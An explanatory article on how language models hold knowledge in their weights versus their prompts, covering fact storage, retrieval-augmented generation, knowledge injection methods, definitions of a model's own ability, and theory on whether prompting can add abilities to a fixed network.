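# Knowledge in a language model's weights and knowledge supplied in its prompt: what each does to the model's own abilities

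## How a language model stores knowledge and how it can be given more

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of the text so far, and a program uses those probabilities to pick one fragment after another, producing answers, essays or code. The model draws on two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is stored during training in the network's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network computes. Contextual knowledge comes with the prompt, as a user's explanation, a few worked examples or a page that a search program fetched, and the model can use it only while that text is part of its input.

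Someone who wants a model to answer from last week's news or a company's manuals can change the model's input or its weights. The extent to which only the second changes the model's own abilities depends on what counts as an ability and on how each method works.

Research on these options took its present shape in 2019 and 2020. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and found that the best model, with no further training, recovered facts roughly as well as a database that an extraction program had built from text. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and showed that it could do many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. The same month, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation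 for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and named the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### Tokens, layers and weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and 96 layers, and each of its vectors is 12,288 numbers long. Like most language models, GPT-3 is a transformer, and every transformer layer does two things to each vector.

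Attention moves information between positions. For each token it compares that token's vector with those of the earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and mixes information from the earlier positions in those proportions. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", attention is the only way for anything about the Needle to reach the final "of", where the network has to produce the next word. The feed-forward layer (many papers write "MLP") then works on each position separately, with no access to the others. The network adds both results to the vector it already had:

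h_new = h_old + a + m

where a is the contribution from attention and m the one from the feed-forward layer. At the top of the stack the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. All the text the network has at that moment, its own output included, is its context. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens of it; some recent models accept as many as a million, according to Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

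Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, checks how much probability the network gave to the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, and it uses an enormous body of general text. Inference means running the trained network to get an output, and in ordinary use it doesn't change the weights. For each input, the network computes new activations, which are the vectors inside it. Contextual knowledge exists inside the network only in these activations.

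### Where facts sit in the weights

Much of the search for stored facts has concentrated on the feed-forward layers, partly because they are so big. They held about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights when Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. A feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are two matrices of weights, and f is a simple function that typically sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K works like a pattern detector, or key: the better x matches it, the more of the corresponding row of V, the value, goes into the output. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for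 every key. Low in the stack it was often a shared last word; higher up it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The tidy picture of one drawer per fact did not survive, though. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual values.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts. They recorded its activations on a prompt about the Space Needle, then ran it again with noise on the tokens that name the Needle, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but put back a few of the clean activations to see which ones restored the answer. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on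 average. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers supply the properties of a subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the position where the model produces the answer. In support, they rewrote a single matrix so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

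A successful edit at some layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tracing and the editing on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The average edit score was 99% at the layer people usually edit and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and knowing where tracing had located the fact explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

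Where facts are stored also varies with the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed the feed-forward account for the GPT family and most LLaMA models. In the Qwen family, early attention layers mattered too, although their tests gave different estimates of how much. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a much more local effect in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing certain single neurons wiped out facts about one person or thing, while the model went on writing fluently. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

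*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account of how facts are stored. Small one-layer transformers trained on random facts stored them in the vectors for the subjects, and the feed-forward layer only selected the attribute that the question called for. With its weights frozen, that layer could do the same for an entirely new set of facts once the subjects had suitable new vectors. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, so it shows that a transformer can store facts this way, but not how much large ones do.

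*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) reports that when a language model became able to use a fact for one kind of task during training, it often could not use it for another, and that different tasks drew on different subsets of weights for the same fact. The 2019 comparison of language models to knowledge bases fails here, because a database returns the same entry however it is queried. This result matters most for anyone who wants to add a fact, since training a model to reproduce a sentence does not guarantee that it will use the sentence's content to answer every question about it.

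### Three routes in one notation

Let q be a question, y an answer and θ (theta) the full set of weights. Tang and colleagues use a notation in which the set-ups differ by one symbol each:

- P(y | q; θ), the bare model
- P(y | c, q; θ), the model with added context c
- P(y | q; θ + Δθ), the model with changed weights

The first expression is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y when given only the question q. Since the model writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the question and the tokens before it. A closed-book test gives the model only the question, while an open-book test also supplies relevant text. The model's unaided ability is what it does when given only the task.

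In-context learning is when a model does a task better because its context contains examples or explanations, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, each an input with its desired output, followed by one input to complete. They left open whether a model learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt automatically. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector for each. For each question, their system computed another vector, retrieved the five or ten passages whose vectors had the largest dot products with it, and joined each passage to the question separately. The language model produced answer probabilities for each passage, and the system averaged them, giving more weight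 to the passages that matched better. The standard version today is simpler and joins the retrieved documents into one long context.

Demonstrations and retrieved passages both enter the network as tokens that attention can draw on. But a person usually chooses the demonstrations, often before the question exists, and they mainly show what the task is and what form an answer should take. A search program chooses the passages in response to the question, and they mainly supply facts. These roles can overlap, since a demonstration can contain a fact and a passage can show a format.

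The routes also combine, as P(y | c, q; θ + Δθ). The original RAG system combined them, because Lewis and colleagues trained both the language model and the question encoder. In what Tang and colleagues describe as standard RAG, θ stays fixed.

### Ways of writing knowledge into the weights

Knowledge injection is any change to the weights after pretraining that gives the model new knowledge. The methods differ in what they train on and in how many of the weights they update.

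- Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on a new body of text, for instance a library of medical papers.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, often prompts paired with the desired answers. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move.
- LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a small addition, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a square matrix 12,288 wide and a thickness ("rank") of 4, that means training about 98,000 numbers in place of 151 million. One can merge BA into the weights or subtract it again later.
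- Direct editing computes the change to a matrix for one chosen fact. The method of Meng and colleagues finds the vector k that stands for the subject and a vector v that would yield the new answer, then alters one feed-forward matrix so that it maps k to v while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.
- Synthetic document finetuning has a model generate many documents (news reports, textbook pages, forum posts) that all take a chosen fact for granted, and fine-tunes on those.
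- Distilling a prompted model into an unprompted one uses two copies. The teacher has the text c in its prompt, the student does not, and training pushes the student's P(y | q; θ + Δθ) towards the teacher's P(y | c, q; θ).

Tang and colleagues cite earlier findings that next-token training on a document alone often fails to make its facts usable, so the system they study first has the model rewrite each document several ways and generate questions and answers about it. The system also combines retrieval with injection by preparing a LoRA addition for every document and, when a question arrives, retrieving the additions instead of the text. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a distillation variant in which a model that reads retrieved evidence is used to train a separate memory. The memory's output then corrects the same model's predictions when it works without the evidence.

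### One invented fact, by each route

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C," into Qwen3 models. Inventing the facts keeps the experiment clean, because the models cannot have learned them in pretraining. The paper's scores are averages over many facts, so the Zorvathine replies below only illustrate the set-ups.

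Suppose the question is how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. The bare model, P(y | q; θ), can use only what it stores about metals in general, so its likely answer is to heat the metal.

If the sentence comes before the question in the prompt, attention can carry "melts when cooled" to the position where the answer begins, and the model can reply that one should cool the metal below −10 °C. This is in-context learning if a user typed the sentence, perhaps with a few sample questions and answers about Zorvathine. It is RAG if a search program found the sentence in a materials handbook because the question contained the word "Zorvathine". O'Neill and colleagues found that accuracy on their invented facts rose from 4% to 91% when the fact was in the prompt.

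Even with the added sentence, the model needs knowledge from its weights to answer some questions. One of their test questions is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The right answer is no, but reaching it requires knowing that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, which isn't in the prompt.

When the conversation ends, the activations are gone and θ is unchanged. If a user asks the same question in a new conversation without the sentence about Zorvathine, the model again answers with the probabilities P(y | q; θ). Its unaided ability has not changed, because neither q nor θ has. A RAG system can fetch the sentence from the handbook again for the next question, and an application that saves old conversations can paste them into new prompts. In both cases, the lasting record is a text file outside the network.

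For the third route, O'Neill and colleagues trained a LoRA addition on 24 varied examples for each fact (rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, contrasts with the ordinary rule) and merged it into the weights. If the training works, the model answers "cool it" to the question about solid Zorvathine in every later conversation, even when nobody has stated the fact there. This lasts until further training disturbs it, as later writes often did in their experiments. The model also uses the merged weights to answer questions about other substances, such as iron.

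## What counts as a model's own ability

Whether information in a prompt changes a model's own abilities depends on what "own ability" means. A model that answers a question about Zorvathine from a sentence in its prompt has the same weights afterwards, which suggests that its own abilities are unchanged. The usual technical term, "intrinsic capability", doesn't settle the question. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses the term for the success rate on a task when experimenters give the model the correct intermediate results that the task builds on. It calls the success rate without this help "natural capability", although that is closer to the everyday meaning of "intrinsic".

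### Three senses of ability

Write s(c, q; θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ answers question q correctly when context c comes with it, and choose a set of questions that stands for the ability of interest. At least three quantities could then count as the model's ability:

- Unaided ability is the average of s(∅, q; θ) over the questions, where ∅ means that the model gets the task and nothing else.
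- Reachable ability is the highest average of s(c, q; θ) that any allowed way of choosing c can produce while θ stays fixed.
- Capacity to learn is how far the average rises when the model gets a given amount of new information, either as context (from s(∅, q; θ) to s(c, q; θ)) or through training (from s(∅, q; θ) to s(∅, q; θ + Δθ)).

Outside information doesn't change a model's unaided ability once the context is gone. Correct answers that the model gives with the Zorvathine sentence in its prompt don't count towards that ability.

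For reachable ability, the claim is true by definition. Reachable ability is the maximum over every allowed context, so supplying one of those contexts can't raise it. Because the claim is true by definition, we can't learn anything about a particular model from it. The important question is how much the fixed weights allow, which takes mathematics and experiments to answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction when it calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Two people may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a prompt gave a model a new ability or brought out an old one, only because one means unaided ability and the other means reachable ability.

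Conversations don't change a model's weights, so a fresh copy of the model learns as well after a million conversations as before. How much a model can learn from a context varies from model to model, and a model can become a better learner within a single context. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which models worked through a series of related tasks in one prompt and learned the later tasks faster than the earlier ones. This improvement lasts only as long as the prompt does. The paper suggests judging this kind of learning by whether the material is new, the forms in which a model can take it in, and how flexibly the model applies what it learned.

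*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares learning through the prompt and learning through the weights under one protocol. Each method gets a sequence of training sets and, after each one, may rewrite a prompt, add to a memory or change the weights, within a fixed compute budget. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B first had to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. A method that rewrites the prompt improved the financial results by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Of the eight methods, only one that fine-tunes the model while holding it close to its previous answers finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. How well a model learns therefore depends on the route and on when it is tested.

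### Contexts that do the work themselves

How meaningful reachable ability is depends on which contexts are allowed. If contexts may contain answers, almost any model that can copy has almost any ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that most practitioners hold a version of the view that a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it does it reliably. Their counterexample is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model gives the right sum, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add.

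Harding and Sharadin add the condition that working on the task must be the best explanation of the output. One test is to vary the input. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The "output 57" prompt fails this test because the answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are. A model that reads the Zorvathine sentence and answers varied questions about it would pass, but the ability it shows is answering from a supplied fact, and it would be a mistake to report that as knowing the fact.

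A definition of ability must also exclude luck, since a program that picks every token at random will sometimes produce any given answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as within a model's ability only if the model's probability of solving it with a fixed amount of computation exceeds a chosen threshold. Problems whose probability of being solved is below a second, tiny threshold count as out of reach for practical purposes.

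### Competence and performance

Linguists have long distinguished ability from behaviour, which can be a poor guide to it. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. Performance directly reflects competence only in an imaginary speaker with no memory limits, distractions or slips. Real speech is full of false starts, so linguists have to work out the knowledge behind it.

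*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates this distinction without assuming that a model knows anything in the human sense. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of panic. Models can also fail at tasks for which they have the competence. They often do worse when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better than when researchers compare the probabilities they give the two sentences. A model may also get a problem wrong when it has to answer at once but right when it can write out intermediate steps.

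Competence in this sense is narrower than reachable ability. An explanation of the answer format and the Zorvathine sentence both count towards reachable ability, because both are contexts. Only the explanation of the format belongs to the "ideal conditions" for competence, because it removes an obstacle, while the Zorvathine sentence supplies the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

The distinction between competence and performance may not apply to models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if it does, a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance is what it does when prompted. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) rejects the comparison. People find sentences harder with each clause nested inside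 another because their working memory is limited. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what current models do with such sentences.

Some evidence on nested sentences counts against this objection. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced. Examples are not extra working memory, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. But it does make a model's failure without any context weak evidence that the model lacks the competence.

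### Where the model ends

All three senses assume a boundary between the model and its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as the function that its architecture and weights compute, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. Under this definition, the program that picks tokens, the hidden instructions in a commercial chatbot and any search tool are conditions of the test rather than parts of the model. They call this choice largely conventional and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that it makes sense to treat something as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation.

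Philosophers have argued about the same boundary in people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address of a museum and walks there, just as Inga does from memory. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Three conditions matter most: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily get the information from it, and automatically trusts it. They also consider a rival picture, the "Naked Mind", made up only of the resources a person can use in any surroundings, and grant that it is interesting in its own right. A language model's unaided ability is the counterpart of the Naked Mind.

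The line between a model and its surroundings is easy to draw when the prompt includes a page for only one question, as in an open-book exam. The page is like a guidebook that Otto consults once, which Clark and Chalmers would hardly count as part of his beliefs. Where the line falls is mostly a matter of fact here, because we can remove the page and test whether the model can answer without it.

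When a model uses a calculator, it writes out a sum, a program works it out, and the result comes back as text. The weights produce the decision to use the calculator, but the arithmetic happens outside them. Whether to count the calculator as part of the model is a matter of convention, and Clark and Chalmers would count one that is always at hand. Whether a tool is fair help depends on the ability being tested. Models do well at puzzles that continue a pattern of letters, but one study found that they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. A reply argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which it does badly without a program to run. If so, such a program is reasonable help in a test of analogy, but not in a test of counting, where it would do the task being tested.

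A notes file that the model writes and rereads in every session comes closest to Otto's notebook. *The Library Theorem* (2026) calls a model with an indexed file store a different cognitive system, provided that the model consults the store rather than bypassing it because it "already knows" the answer. Models can fail to meet that condition. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave four GPT-5-class models a context too short for the task. The models recalled none of five facts without a memory store, and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one. Every fact they missed was in the store, but they read from it only once per run and retrieved eight items, after writing up to 17. Khan and Lipizzi therefore don't count that store as part of the agent's working memory, though they do count one that a program consults before every action.

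Automatic trust is another difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically endorse what a language model tells them, so a model used well is something they consult, not an extension of their minds. The same worry applies to a model that rereads its own notes, since the notes may contain its mistakes. Khan and Lipizzi also discuss an older objection from the philosophers Adams and Aizawa, that even the closest connection can't show that a resource is part of thinking rather than an input to it. Khan and Lipizzi concede this and claim only that the store does the same job as working memory.

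Even so, the notes file can greatly expand what the system can do. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a frozen model with a memory it can read and write can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so carry out any algorithm. Without the memory, a deterministic model that reads strings of limited length is equivalent to a far weaker machine. Whether to credit the model or the larger system is a choice of words, but a copy of the weights without the file can't do everything the combination can.

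Saved vectors are harder to classify as weights or context. For each token, attention computes a key, which later positions are compared with, and a value, which they take information from. A key-value cache saves these vectors so that the network needn't process the same text twice. It has the same effect as the text, so it is context in another format. The vectors in a soft prefix are set directly by training, and in general no text would produce them. They stay fixed in use, as weights do, but sit in front of the question like context. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) classes both soft prefixes and learned key-value vectors as memory outside the core model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* lists one such method, Cartridges, among those that work without weight changes, but describes its weight updates as "sparse" in a table. Whether to count a soft prefix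 as context is a convention, and the choice affects measurements of a model's ability. A soft prefix can take a model beyond its reachable ability if the allowed contexts are strings of text, but not if they include any vectors.

The last case is a LoRA addition loaded for a single query, as in Tang and colleagues' system. Since (W₀ + BA)x = W₀x + B(Ax), the output is the same whether the addition is merged into the weights or runs beside them. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, changing the weights creates a new model, so a second model answers the query and the original returns afterwards. They add that if very little fine-tuning brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. For the user, the addition behaves like a retrieved page, which is loaded for one question and then removed. Although there is a fact about which numbers produced the answer,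 it is a matter of convention whether "the model" means the bare network, the network with this addition or the system with its whole library of additions.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

A closed-book test, which allows no sources or tools, estimates a model's unaided ability. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), for instance, models get questions about obscure facts that have more than one verified account, and an answer counts as complete only if it gives every account and no wrong one. Failure doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, because the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. Such a test also covers only what its designers thought to ask. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tries to avoid this limit by asking models for everything they know about 10,000 people, places and other things, then checking their statements against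 reference texts.

An open-book test measures a model's success with one particular supply of text, which is only one point within its reachable ability. It also sets a different task from a closed-book test. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes outside memory as turning recall into recognition, because the model only has to recognise and use what is relevant in the text instead of recovering the information from its weights. Training can affect these two abilities differently. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text, and the largest scored 3.8% on a closed-book test of simple facts, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. On questions with supporting text, the confidence of models trained this way was a better guide to whether they were right than that of ordinary models.

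An open-book score can still include a good deal of prior knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without search tools on benchmarks designed to test searching. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of the questions with no tools and gained 49.4 points from search. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools and gained only 28.5 points. The final score alone would not have shown how much of each model's performance came from searching. The obvious control is to run the same questions closed-book, and invented facts such as Zorvathine make this easier. The difference between the two scores then also gives some evidence of the model's capacity to learn, which neither score measures by itself.

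*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports separate scores for answering from the weights, answering with search, keeping to a supplied document and answering questions about images, and ranks models by the average of the four. If their other scores were equal, a model that scored 80% from its weights and 40% with search would tie with one that scored 40% from its weights and 80% with search, although only the first would be much use without a search tool.

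## Whether a prompt can add an ability to a fixed network

The view that a prompt leaves a model's own abilities unchanged often rests on a short argument:

1. Running a model leaves its weights fixed.
2. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible context.
3. So a context can only select among behaviours that the model already has, and cannot add one.

The first line is enough for unaided ability. The argument matters more for reachable ability, which is what the fixed weights can do given some context. If "already has" means "would show in some context", line 3 is true by definition. It is a substantial claim only if pretraining leaves a model with a limited stock of behaviours, so that prompting is closer to selecting an existing behaviour than to programming a new one.

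### Fixed weights and temporary weight changes

Ordinary inference doesn't touch the stored weights, but a context changes the computation on a question just as a small change to the weights would. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this for a transformer layer, in which attention passes a vector to the feed-forward part at each token. Call that vector a when the context is absent and a′ when it is present, and let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward part. With the context, the layer computes Wa′. Without the context, it would compute the same thing if someone replaced W with W + ΔW, where

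ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly the missing part, W(a′ − a).

Suppose that W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), that a is (1, 0) and that a′ is (1, 1). With the context, the layer computes Wa′ = (3, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), so the changed matrix W + ΔW has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), and it turns a into the same (3, 1). ΔW has rank one because it is one column of numbers times one row. LoRA trains additions of this kind when its rank is set to one, and the edit that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris was also a rank-one addition.

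In a complete transformer, the equivalent change also includes an added vector in each layer. Dherin and colleagues tested this equivalence, with the vectors included, on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the task of fitting a straight-line rule to examples. The outputs of the network with the prompt matched those of the network with changed weights and no prompt to within about 0.000001.

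No computer calculates ΔW when a model processes a prompt. The equivalence holds for any prompt, even in a network with untrained weights, so it can't show by itself that a model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also wrote the changes that build up with each prompt token as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way. Their better evidence comes from comparing the prompt's effect with real fine-tuning on the same examples, again in linear regression. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem and leaves the study of models trained on language to later work.

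The first premise is literally true, but the network can still compute differently on a question when a context is added. Anyone who thinks a small weight edit can give a model a new ability needs a reason to deny that a context with the same effect on the same question can do so. One reason might be that the effect disappears when the context is removed. Another is that a and a′ depend on the token the network is processing, so each token needs its own ΔW, while a real edit applies the same ΔW to all inputs.

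Dherin and colleagues narrowed the second gap. In a single-layer model, they computed one fixed matrix that best approximated the separate changes for up to 100 sample queries. The more samples they used, the more closely the model without the prompt matched the prompted model on queries outside the sample. Saving such a matrix in the network would be knowledge injection, and would also change the model's unaided ability.

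### Fixed responses and outside information

The second premise also holds if "response" means the probabilities of the next tokens, not the tokens a program then picks at random. But the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a fixed rule for responding can still depend on outside information. A pocket calculator's circuits determine its answer to every sum, but the user has to supply the numbers. Similarly, the Qwen3 models' weights let them use the sentence about Zorvathine, but the fact had to come from the sentence.

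A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that a prompt adds facts but no skills. Whether that is right depends on which of a trained network's skills a prompt can draw on, and how.

### Prompting as Bayesian inference

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact version of the idea that prompts select. It starts from an idealised picture of pretraining. A task, written τ (tau), is a source of sequences with fixed probabilities, such as a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Training repeatedly draws a task from a distribution P(τ), draws a sequence from that task, and adjusts the network to predict each next token. The sequence is the network's only information about which task it has been given.

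The best predictions on average under these conditions are those of a mixture over all the tasks:

ξ(next | so far) = ∫ P(next | so far, τ) · P(τ | so far) dτ

This prediction is an average of the predictions under each task, weighted by the task's probability given the sequence so far. That probability, called the posterior, is proportional to P(so far | τ) · P(τ) by Bayes' rule. A flexible enough network, trained to the optimum, gives the same predictions as this weighted average. It adapts to a new sequence through its activations alone.

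A prompt is the start of the sequence, so it multiplies the weight of each task by the probability that the task would have produced that prompt. It doesn't change each task's own predictions. A task whose probability was zero in pretraining therefore stays at zero after any prompt. This is line 3 of the argument in mathematical form, with the pretraining tasks as the stock of behaviours.

Genewein and colleagues then ask when a prompt can be optimal, meaning that the prompted network predicts the target as well as any predictor could. A long enough prompt can always be optimal if the target is a single task that had non-zero probability in pretraining (or non-zero density, if the tasks vary continuously). The prompt only needs to provide enough evidence for that task that the posterior concentrates on it.

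They also describe two cases in which optimal prompting may be impossible. In one, the target is a mixture of tasks, so the network should spread probability across them at first and concentrate it on one as evidence arrives. In the other, the target is a substantially new task, which requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. An unfamiliar value within a familiar range doesn't count as substantially new. For example, if training sampled coins from the full range of biases, a coin whose exact bias never came up isn't a new task.

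### One coin and two coins

Suppose that pretraining used coins of every bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. After h heads and t tails, the mixture predicts heads with probability

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

With no flips, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5. Putting 20 heads and 80 tails before the real sequence prepares the network for a coin of bias 0.2 by changing the prediction to 21/102, or about 0.206. A longer prefix in the same proportions brings the prediction closer to 0.2. Prompting works for this target, which is a single task from pretraining.

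Now suppose someone picks a coin with bias 0.2 or one with bias 0.8, with equal chances, and flips it repeatedly. The ideal predicted probability of heads starts at 0.5. After one head, the second coin is four times as likely as the first, so the prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the second coin is about a million times as likely, and the prediction is about 0.80. The prediction never exceeds 0.8, because neither coin has a higher chance of landing heads.

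The table compares this ideal with what the pretrained mixture predicts after three different prefixes.

| Real flips so far | Ideal | No prefix | 2 heads, 2 tails | 8 heads, 4 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10 tails | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The prefix of eight heads and four tails is nearly right after one head and after ten, but it leans towards heads from the start and is far off if the coin is the one that mostly lands tails. Only a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails gives heads a probability of 0.5 at the start. Among those, the empty prefix is nearly right after one head but too high after ten. The prefix with two heads and two tails is too low after one head but nearly right after ten.

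If all biases start out equally likely, the posterior over biases after any sequence of flips has a single peak, which narrows as the prefix gets longer. The target needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and no sequence of flips can produce them from this starting point. A prefix can keep two peaks if pretraining already had two, for example because it used only two coins, but Genewein and colleagues regard such exceptions as rare and somewhat artificial.

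### Prefixes and weight tuning in small networks

Genewein and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and an LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a running memory. They trained both on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, then tried to adapt them to each target with four kinds of prefix and five ways of changing weights. The simplest prefix was the best of all possible series of six actual flips. The most flexible was a soft prompt, which consists of six vectors placed before the flips.

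For the single coin of bias 0.2, a soft prompt brought both networks to optimal predictions. Real flips fell short because, under the formula, six flips with one head give a prediction of 0.25 and six with none give 0.125. For the two-coin target, no prefix of any kind reached the optimum, and lengthening the prefix to 25 didn't help. Changing all the weights reached it, as did LoRA on the transformer. Soft prompts lie outside the Bayesian theory, since no sequence of tokens produces them, but the theory still predicted where they would fail.

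One result fits poorly with the idea that a prompt only selects among tasks learned in pretraining. With a soft prompt, an untrained transformer came close to the optimum on both random coins and the two-coin target, although its predictions got worse quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to tune the prompt. The same method did very little for an untrained LSTM.

How far this applies to large language models depends on how closely they approximate the ideal mixture, which limited data and imperfect training may prevent, and on how broad that mixture is. Genewein and colleagues consider a theoretical predictor, the Solomonoff mixture, that gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate. A suitable prompt can make it approximate any such process arbitrarily closely over a chosen stretch of tokens, but the prompt may have to be very long, and whether short prompts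 would suffice is an open problem. The limits of Bayesian prompting therefore depend on how narrow the pretraining mixture is. It is hard to say what would count as substantially new for a large language model because nobody can write down its pretraining mixture.

### Eliciting skills and combining them

In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a similar limit by looking at how attention works. If three words of a question have attention shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix now takes half the total, the words keep 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their order and their ratios don't change. If λ is the share that goes to a one-vector prefix, the output becomes

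λ · (a fixed vector from the prefix) + (1 − λ) · (the old output)

Within one attention layer, a prefix can shift the output in a certain direction but can't change which parts of the question the layer attends to, while changing the weights can do both.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while the best prefix they could train for that task got 0%.

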